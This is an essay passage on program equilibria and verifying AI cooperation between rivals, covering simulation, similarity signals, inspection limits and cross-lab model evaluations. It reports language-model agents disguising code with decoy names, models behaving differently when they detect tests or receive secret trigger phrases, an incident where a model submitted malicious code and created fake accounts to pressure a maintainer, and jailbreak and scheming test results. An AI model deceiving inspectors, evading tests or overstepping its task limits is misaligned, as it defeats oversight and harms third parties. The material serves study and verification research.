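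In the main experiment, agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, an agent studied its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a strategy in words, and turned it into a new program, which played ten rounds. The new program could also read the opponent's current code while it ran. The experiment used two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

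Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score and others to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deceit. They invited a third group to mislead opponents whenever it helped. All three kinds scored best against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds. The deceptive agents did not outscore their opponents by much.

The researchers then used the average scores to simulate which kind of agent would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two populations were stable, one of cooperative agents and one of deceptive agents. The researchers call these results approximate program equilibria because they did not check them against every program an agent might have written.

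It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, settling on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat works because the players meet again, so much of this cooperation may have depended on repeated play, and cooperation of that kind fails when a single defection can end the contest.

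A smaller test relied more directly on code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code resembles their own, a looser version of CliqueBot. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves, although the two in each match were written independently. But these programs too could take past moves into account, and the instructions encouraged them to start by cooperating.

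The deceptive agents wrote programs whose appearance was meant to mislead. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the strategies, and it rarely found this tactic except among agents that were allowed to deceive. In one Coin Game match, an agent worked out that its opponent always followed the same simple rule for choosing a coin. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step and pick the best reply. To hide this, it proposed bland names for the key functions, a decoy function that looked like a simple rule but never made a decision, and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program kept some of the bland names but left out the decoy, and it had no comment because the coding instructions forbade them. Anyone who traced what the program did could have found that it predicted the opponent's next step.

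Tricks like these can fool a reader that judges code by how it looks. They would not fool DupocBot, because it defects when it has no proof, and a misleading name cannot make a false statement provable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not include formal proof in their experiments, so none of the agents had this safeguard. They leave open whether programs written by language models could meet that standard of proof.

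## Predicting the other side by simulation or similarity

When a program's behavior cannot feasibly be proved, as with large AI models, a rival that holds a copy can still run it and see what it does, without understanding how it works. The simplest program that uses this method runs the opponent's program and copies its action. As the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explained to Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, this works if A submits the copying program first and B then chooses a program, because B knows that A's program will match whatever B's does. If both sides submit the copying program at the same time, the two programs run each other without end.

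### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ended this regress with a program that has two instructions:

- With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
- Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action.

When two of these ε-grounded programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it. But at every level the program has a chance ε of cooperating without running a simulation, which ends the chain. Each level then copies the move of the one below it, so both sides always cooperate. The chain contains 1/ε programs on average, counting the one at the top, or 20 if ε is 5%. A computer can easily run that many if each is short.

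The payoffs show why neither side would gain by submitting something else. In the table from the first section, B's restraint is always worth 3 to A, and A's own restraint always costs A 1. Suppose B submits the ε-grounded program and A submits one that cooperates with probability *p*. B's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and A's average payoff is

3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

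Always defecting (*p* = 0) earns A an average of 3ε, or 0.15 when ε is 5%, while always cooperating (*p* = 1) earns 2. As long as ε is below 2/3, A's payoff rises with *p*, so A does best by always cooperating.

The formula also shows that the program cooperates about as often as its opponent does. If A cooperates 95% of the time, B's program also cooperates about 95% of the time, and A gets slightly less than 2. CliqueBot would defect every time. Against a program that always defects, the ε-grounded program loses ε on average, while DupocBot loses nothing. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer.

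Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, treating each simulation in the chain as an imaginary round. Ordinary repeated play fails when a single defection can end the contest, but a defection in a simulated round harms nobody and still changes what the real program does.

### Which agreements simulation can sustain

The simple version can fail with three players. Each program has to simulate two opponents, each of which simulates two more, so the number of simulations can double at every level. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that if ε is 10%, the process has at most a one in nine chance of ever stopping.

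They solve this by having each program first draw a random number that determines which imaginary round it is in. A program in round one acts immediately. A program in a later round simulates all the players in the earlier rounds by controlling the random numbers it passes to them. Every simulation is therefore in an earlier round than the program that started it, so the process has to end. A simulated program has no information about how many rounds come after its own, so it cannot detect that it is in a simulation.

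Cooper and colleagues prove that if all the programs receive the same random numbers, simulation can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player more than its guaranteed minimum. The folk theorem for programs that compare texts covers almost exactly the same outcomes. Simulation can sustain only a smaller set of outcomes if each program has its own random numbers.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the gap with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. The other two can limit the defector to 9, but only if both hire a lawyer. Suppose the first pirate's program defects at random three times in four, and the other two each simulate it and hire a lawyer if they see a defection. Their simulations use separate random numbers, so sometimes only one of them hires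 a lawyer. Overall, the first pirate averages 10.75, which is better than cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no program that relies purely on simulation and reliably stops can keep all three pirates cooperating.

The gap disappears when each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff whatever the others do, as in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma above. It could matter for a treaty among several states or companies if its penalties work only when everyone applies them together. The parties could close the gap by agreeing on a public source of random numbers, which seems easy to negotiate compared with the rest of the treaty.

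Another example from the same paper shows why one test may not be enough. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to Player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can be fair and return $4, or be greedy and keep everything. Suppose Player 1 simulates Player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulated program is fair. Player 2 can then submit a program that is greedy a quarter of the time. This program passes the test 75% of the time and averages $3 when it does, for an overall average of $2.25, compared with $2 for always being fair. If Player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, the same program averages only $1.69, so Player 2 does better by always being fair.

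### When only one side can simulate the other

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses everything. Alice expects it to defect, so she walks away and neither gains anything. Bobble then shares enough of the AI's code to let Alice simulate it for $7,000.

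Bobble would always cheat if Alice never ran the simulation and never cheat if she always ran it, in which case she would be wasting her money. In the cooperative equilibrium, she runs it five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI without checking, and the AI cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Walking away is also an equilibrium, so the ability to simulate doesn't guarantee the better result.

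A lower simulation price makes Bobble defect less often, but it doesn't make Alice simulate more. She simulates five times in six because that rate makes cheating and honesty equally profitable for Bobble, and the rate doesn't depend on her costs. At $1,000 per simulation, Bobble defects only 1% of the time, while above $20,000 Alice walks away from the arrangement. This suggests that cheaper inspections in general may improve the inspected side's conduct even if the number of inspections stays the same.

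Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that uses few enough resources makes a better equilibrium available to both players. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not meet this condition. In their model, the simulating player learns what the other will do and then does whatever is best for itself, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always to race. The ε-grounded program avoids this because its code forces it to copy the other player's move.

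The ability to simulate can also do harm. In one of the paper's games, A would normally get 2 and B 1. Once A can read B's decision in advance, B can commit to an option that A has to accommodate, and the payoffs are reversed. In another, two people could run a profitable business together, but one of them could simulate the other's choice of password and steal the money. The other expects this and refuses to join, so neither earns the profit. Governments have many secrets that a rival could exploit in the same way. A simulation good enough to predict whether a rival will honour a treaty might also predict how far it would give way in a negotiation.

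All of this assumes that the simulated program is the one the other party will actually run. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a party might hand over fake code or change the code after sharing it. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality, and they expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. An agent that could tell the difference would cooperate in the simulation and defect afterwards.

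### When the two sides write their programs separately

The programs described so far cooperate with copies of themselves, but rivals might each choose a different design. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many of the programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether other programs cooperate more widely than CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The four it considers are the ε-grounded program, DupocBot, PrudentBot and a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". Any two of these four cooperate with each other, and each pair is a program equilibrium, as long as ε is at most 2/3 and PrudentBot is slightly more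 tolerant than in its original form.

DupocBot, which reasons about its opponent, can cooperate with the ε-grounded program, which only runs its opponent. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program will cooperate, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. The ε-grounded program then cooperates too, either outright or because it copies DupocBot. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. (This argument ignores the limit on proof length.) For DupocBot, facing the ε-grounded program is much like facing another DupocBot, because the ε-grounded program ends up doing whatever DupocBot does.

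PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against unconditional defectors. The ε-grounded program cooperates with everyone at least a fraction ε of the time, so it fails this test if PrudentBot requires certainty. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore requires only that the opponent defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ, and the two programs cooperate if θ is no higher than 1 − ε. If ε is 5%, they cooperate when θ is 95%, but when θ is 96%, PrudentBot defects and the ε-grounded program cooperates only 5% of the time.

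So rivals would not have to agree on a text or know which of the four designs the other had picked. They would still have to compare tolerances and avoid designs that are friendly but incompatible, such as CupodBot, which DupocBot exploits.

The Prisoner's Dilemma also makes compatibility look easier than it is, since it offers only one way to cooperate. Two governments that sincerely want restraint could write programs that set different limits on training runs, and each program might then treat the other's limit as a defection. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers have not settled how harshly a program should punish small departures like these. They have not even formally defined the robustness they are looking for.

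### Cooperating with whoever is similar

Simulating the other side requires its whole program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what two sides could achieve if each saw only one number measuring how different their programs are. A mediator might supply the number, or the two sides might be able to see that their programs came from the same code base.

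In the simplest version, each side chooses a threshold, and the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each side. A side's program cooperates if its number is no higher than its threshold. Suppose both choose a threshold of 1. The gap is 0 and the error never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate and get 2. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the gap grows to 0.1. A now cooperates 80% of the time and B 90%, which gives A an average of 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9. A does worse because it cannot become less cooperative without also becoming less similar to B, which makes B cooperate less often.

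Full cooperation is only one of the equilibria. If both sides choose a threshold of 0.5, each cooperates half the time and gets an average payoff of 1, and neither gains by changing its threshold alone. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that a single number measuring how different two programs are can sustain the same range of outcomes as full access to code, if the measure is suitably chosen. Under more natural measures, two exact copies always appear at least as similar as any other pair. The researchers also prove that in symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with some further conditions, the best equilibrium under such a measure gives both sides the same payoff. This rules out the lopsided deals that code-reading programs can sustain. Intuitively, the side with the lower payoff could submit a copy of the other side's program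 instead.

The researchers then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5, and trained two networks in turn, each to score as well as possible against the other. The 26 runs that started from random networks generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network against copies of itself and against random opponents, which taught it to cooperate with the copies and defect against the random opponents. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation. The average score over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

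The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training, but quickly became somewhat less cooperative when they began to adapt to each other. This suggests that cooperation between similar programs can survive some self-interested adjustment, but only if someone builds it in first.

### How language models respond to being told they are similar

In that model, a side that changes its program also changes the number its rival sees, so ordinary self-interest is enough to explain cooperation. Cooperation is harder to explain when the number is fixed before either side decides. Suppose A learns that B reasons almost exactly as it does. Under *causal decision theory*, A should still race, since its choice cannot influence B's. Under *evidential decision theory*, A should treat its choice as evidence about B's. If B makes the same choice as A with probability *b* and otherwise races,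 restraint is worth 2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 3*b* − 1 to A and racing is worth 0, so A should choose restraint if *b* is above one-third. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

AI models are a practical test case because many of them are copies or near-copies of one another. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points, and said that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. They varied the percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and collected ten answers for each decision. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

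| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from never to always, reaching full cooperation at 60–80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rose to 70% at 80% similarity, then fell to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

The six models in the first row came close to following the evidential calculation. With the payoffs in this experiment, the threshold is 50% instead of one-third. When Kundu and colleagues lowered the threshold by making the other side's cooperation more valuable, the models they retested from this group switched to cooperation at much lower levels of similarity. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own score and rarely about the common good. GPT 5.4 mini, by contrast, reasoned that defection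 was better whatever the other agent did, even when the two were 100% similar. Language models therefore differ in which decision theory they follow, and a model that defects regardless of similarity can exploit one that cooperates because of it.

The effect was sensitive to wording. When the researchers described the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. The effect was also weaker in a three-player game, where DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, though Gemini still cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity upwards.

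A more serious problem is that the models' decisions depended little on where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told them that it was based on one of ten tests, which ranged from moral dilemmas to coin tosses. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified agreement on coin tosses or die rolls as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Anyone who controls such a score can easily deceive an agent that trusts it into cooperating.

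Genuine similarity scores were not much safer. The researchers computed how often the five models agreed on four of the tests, and also had each model read another's answers and explanations and judge the similarity. Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%, except for computed agreement on a very hard academic exam, where the models' answers differed widely. A model could therefore rate GPT 5.4 mini, one of the five, as highly similar and cooperate, and GPT 5.4 mini would still defect.

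Even so, the models cooperated a good deal when they played each other using the similarity scores. Each model got 1 point if both defected and 2 if both cooperated. They averaged 1.73 points with similarity scores based on moral dilemmas, but only 1.02 with scores computed from the hard exam. When the models judged their own similarity on that exam, the average rose to 1.62. They overrated how alike they were, which earned them more points only because enough of their partners made the same mistake.

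### Why governments are harder to predict

Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that a person can roughly model someone else but can't run them like a program. A government's published rules and many employees give a rival more to study, but the rival still can't run the government like a program to predict what it will do.

The closest thing a government has to such a simulation is a war game in which its own officials play the other side. These officials rely on their own guesses about what the rival wants, and nothing that happens in the game binds the rival's leaders. The ε-grounded program gives its opponent a reason to cooperate because it simulates the opponent's actual program, so an opponent that would defect in reality also defects in the simulation. In a war game, the rival's real choice has no effect on the simulated one, so the rival does not have that reason to cooperate.

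Similarity is no easier to establish. Washington and Beijing face much the same decision about AI, but they differ in their institutions, their information and probably their beliefs about the danger. Nobody has a credible way to measure how alike their reasoning is, and each would want to exaggerate its similarity to a cooperative rival. Even with the lower threshold of one-third, A's leaders would have to believe that their own restraint was good evidence of B's, and many would treat the two decisions as separate, as GPT 5.4 mini did.

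These methods apply more directly if governments or companies hand some decisions to AI models. A model can be copied and run many times, and two rivals might use the same one. Yet Kundu and colleagues note that two AI agents are exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, surrounding software and instructions. Rival governments would probably give their agents different instructions, and a single secret line telling one agent to defect could undo the effect of everything else they shared.

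## How much each side must be able to see

Real inspections are partial, so inspectors may read almost everything a rival shows them and still miss an important hidden instruction. For example, a company may let outsiders question its model but not copy it, and a government may publish its rules but not its orders. Duclaux and colleagues extended the program game to such cases to find out how much each side must see before mutual restraint can hold.

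### Acting on a belief about the other program

In this version, A's program receives a *belief* instead of the text of B's program. A belief is a list of the programs B might have submitted, with a probability for each. B's actual program determines which belief A's program receives, but several programs may produce the same belief. If every program B could submit produces the same belief, it gives A's program no information about B's choice, and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If the belief always gives B's actual program a probability of 1, the game is the original program game.

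Each program also needs a rule for acting on its belief. Duclaux and colleagues use a *caution parameter*, α, between 0 and 1. For each program on the list, A's program works out whether it would cooperate if it were certain it faced that program. It then adds the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α.

Suppose A's program is a version of DupocBot, which requires proof that its opponent will cooperate. It assigns a 60% probability to B having submitted DupocBot, 25% to CooperateBot and 15% to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, which total 85%, so it cooperates if α is 0.8 but defects if α is 0.9. When it cooperates, it takes a risk that the original DupocBot never takes, because B may have submitted DefectBot, and A would then get −1.

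The researchers tested this rule on the same eight programs as before. They generated the beliefs from a measure of distance between programs. If B submits program *i*, the probability that A's program assigns to program *j* is proportional to

exp(−d(*i*, *j*)/*s*),

where d is the distance between the two and *s* sets the amount of blur. A small *s* concentrates the belief on the true program, and a large one spreads it evenly over all eight. For *behavioral signals*, the distance is the number of opponents against which the two programs act differently. For *code-similarity signals*, it is the number of edits that would turn the structure of one program's code into that of the other, relative to the size of the larger one.

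The *transparency level* is the share of uncertainty about the other side's program that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. If the other side has eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is three bits. A transparency level of 0.48 leaves 1.56 bits, about as much as there would be with three equally likely programs.

The table shows the lowest transparency level at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

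| Caution (α) | Behavioral signals | Code-similarity signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioral signals and α at 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency level of 0.47, and full cooperation becomes possible at 0.48. Programs with α at 0.5 need very little information. A level of 0.14 narrows eight candidates to the equivalent of about six, and a level of 0.07 narrows them to about seven. Programs that require certainty need full transparency, whichever signal they get.

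Duclaux and colleagues also ran their population simulations at each level. At or above the threshold, every population reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of behavioral transparency where they cycled without settling. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level.

### What eight toy programs cannot show

The 0.48 figure measures uncertainty about which of eight known programs the other side has submitted, starting from equal odds. It is not a suitable target for inspectors, because nobody can list all the decision procedures that a government or an AI company might be using, and without that list there is no total from which to calculate a share.

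Owners in the experiment also could not fake their signals. An owner could look more cooperative only by choosing a different program from the eight. A real rival would try to look cooperative while staying free to defect.

The thresholds depend on the decision rule as well as on the information available. Whenever transparency is above zero, each of the eight programs produces a slightly different belief, so a program written to decode these patterns could identify its opponent exactly. The eight programs only add up probabilities and compare the total with α, so below the threshold they don't use the available information that would distinguish a cooperator from a defector.

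The single threshold at each level of caution also depends on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes nobody has been able to determine. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but for the more cautious programs it also appears at some low levels, then disappears and returns as transparency increases. Duclaux and colleagues therefore do not claim a single threshold in that case. They also have not proved that more transparency always helps, because extra information changes what programs do as well as what they can detect.

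The general pattern is more believable than any of the numbers. A side needs to see everything if it demands certainty, but only a rough signal if it will accept good odds. The two kinds of signal also gave different thresholds at the same level of caution, so the kind of signal matters as well as the amount of information.

### Changes the other side cannot see

A theorem in the same paper deals with the kind of information that inspection must supply. Write τ_B(*a*) for the belief that B's program receives when A submits program *a*. A has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program *a*, every belief μ that A's program might receive and every action *x*, there is another program *a*′ such that:

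- τ_B(*a*′) = τ_B(*a*), so B's program cannot distinguish *a*′ from *a*;
- run(*a*′‖μ) = *x*, so *a*′ takes action *x* when it receives μ.

A side has undetectable deviations if it can make its program do anything without changing what the other side sees. The theorem covers *pure* equilibria, in which neither side picks its program at random. If both sides have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only one is mutual racing, so inspection does not lead to cooperation.

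To prove this, suppose A and B have submitted programs that both restrain. A then replaces its program with a lookalike that races. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it still restrains, and A's payoff rises from 2 to 3. The original pair of programs was therefore not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out any other outcome in which one side could gain by changing its action alone. Conversely, every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, because each side can submit a program that ignores its input and takes the equilibrium action.

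In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual restraint fails even if only one side can deviate undetected. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in any pure equilibrium, that side must be making its best reply to the other side's action, and the best reply in this game is always to race. The other side can guarantee itself at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so it will not accept −1 for holding back, and it races too. Complete openness in Washington would therefore not secure restraint if Beijing could still change course unseen, and vice versa.

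Deviations can be undetectable even at a high transparency level. For example, eight programs could form four pairs whose members look identical but always take opposite actions. Inspection that reveals the pair but not the member removes two of the three bits of uncertainty, so the transparency level is 0.67. That is well above the 0.48 that was enough in the experiment, but the theorem shows that mutual restraint is impossible. It is still impossible with 1,024 programs in 512 such pairs, where the level is 0.9.

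An inspection is useful only to the extent that it shows how the other side behaves. B could read a million lines of A's code and learn nothing useful if a single line it isn't allowed to read can override the rest. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to a principle about employment contracts that Bengt Holmström published in 1979. It holds that an extra signal can improve a contract only if it provides information about the worker's effort beyond what the results already show.

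### Questioning a model from outside

The easiest access for a company to grant is letting the other side send its model questions and read the answers. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if B observes A's model only on a set of test inputs, A can change what the model does on every other input without B noticing. Testing can deter this only if the model cannot distinguish tests from real use.

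If a model that defects in one situation out of 1,000 cannot distinguish tests from real use, it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests but only a 5% chance of passing 3,000. If it can distinguish them, or if its owner has trained it to defect on receiving a secret phrase, it will pass any number of tests.

A case from July 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a model's behavior in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's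 incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulations. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

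A rival who asked the model what it thought of such attacks would have heard reassuring answers and learned little about what it would do. In the theorem's terms, the answers were a signal only loosely connected to how the model behaved. This can happen even if nobody designed the model to mislead.

Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which built the models, and AISI, a government institute, disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If they cannot agree, a rival with less access is unlikely to settle the question.

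Bad behavior in a test is easier to interpret than good behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Outside testers can find such faults before a model reaches the public. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) described tests of GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, in environments simulated entirely by other language models. The model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A tester can give a rival good reason to distrust a model, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe to rely on.

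### Looking at a model from inside

If A hands over its model's weights, B can run the model as often as it likes and record all the activity inside it. B would still need to know that A really uses this model, which a later section covers. Even if B knew that, it might not be able to tell from the weights what the model will do.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might make believable promises to each other, compares this to biology. Researchers had mapped all the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, but after years of work they still mostly did not understand how its nervous system functions. The essay argues that separately trained AI systems might understand each other even less well than people understand one another, because people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living together.

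The essay also considers whether AI systems might redesign themselves to be easy to read if this won them better agreements. But a system could secretly change something in its surroundings before the redesign, and an inspector who examined only the finished system would miss it. Another possibility is to build a system from separate parts that inspectors can check one at a time. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough, because the system as a whole could use trustworthy parts for an untrustworthy purpose.

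*Interpretability* research tries to work out what the activity inside a model means. Two leading teams in the field have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The Anthropic team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

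Inspectors can monitor many models with little effort by reading the reasoning the models write out before they answer. Lindsey's reason for urgency is that this text may become less informative as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

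Methods that examine a model's internal activity are improving. Anthropic's team has had some success translating this activity into text, and the company already uses such tools to monitor its models. But Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard, and Anthropic has no wish to disguise its own models from itself. An inspector from a rival country would have to allow for the possibility that the model's owner had the same tools and had trained the model until the tools showed nothing suspicious.

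How much the limits of today's interpretability tools matter depends on how cautious the inspecting side is. In a trust dilemma, imperfect tools could give a government enough confidence to cooperate, but a government that requires proof cannot get it from them.

### Rival developers testing each other's models

Competing AI developers came closest to mutual inspection in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) published its half in August as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the interface that Anthropic sells to the public. Each company switched off some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI's testers could send requests and read the models' answers and reasoning, but they did not work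 with the weights.

The results were mixed:

- The Claude models were generally good at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. They did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one test of this kind.
- They were less robust than o3 and o4-mini against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.
- On questions that tested whether they would make things up, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more things up.
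- In tests of *scheming*, or pursuing hidden aims by deceptive means, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it did not.

In one small example of a model's conduct not matching its words, a tester tried to trick Opus 4 into revealing a password. The model recognised the trick and wrote that it would not give in, but included the password in its explanation.

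Anthropic also found weaknesses when it tested OpenAI's models. OpenAI acknowledged that its models cooperated with misuse and flattered users too readily, and said both problems were already research priorities. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that models trained to reason resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Each company published unflattering facts about a competitor, and neither appears to have suffered much as a result.

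OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. Each company knew its own models better than the other's, which made exact comparisons unfair. The testers had also designed the situations to be difficult, so the failure rates do not show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. Some of the attacks the testers ran against Claude were unchanged copies of attacks that people had developed against particular OpenAI models.

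The exercise would have been a weak way to check a promise of restraint. It covered only publicly available models, so neither company learned what the other was building. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which the exercise did not cover. But the companies had set out to find faults rather than verify an agreement, and they found them with little burden on either.

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly went further. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on a later plan. According to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), the plan had reached the stage of formal contracts before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan, a financial columnist, guesses at what those reasons were. A tester learns where a rival's model fails and can use the model's answers to train a cheaper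 imitation. A written warning from a competitor would also be awkward evidence in court if the company released the model anyway and it caused harm. Because a company can avoid creating such a record by refusing to be tested, Ehsan concludes that testing would have to be compulsory.

In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust exemption, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Common standards would help each company know what to look for in the others, but would not by themselves give anyone access.

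Independent evaluators could provide that access without showing one competitor another's secrets. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding such work, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Those doubts grew in October, when a Reuters investigation found that both companies had sought control over what outside auditors published, as summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Some cuts may be justified, but if the inspected company decides what a report leaves out, a rival who reads it cannot tell whether the company removed a trade secret or concealed a fault.

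### Opening all research to the rival

A much more radical proposal would let rivals see each other's research as it happens. This is the central mechanism of Plan A, an arms control deal between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, which also published the AI 2027 scenario. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a staff member of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls this idea "total research transparency" and largely supports it.

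Roughly speaking, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher could see, including training code, model designs and the results of experiments. Other researchers could also run any experiment that one researcher could run, including further training of existing models. Customer data would stay private. Researchers could run experiments on a model, but they could not see or copy its weights. If one side disliked what the other was doing, the two sides would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

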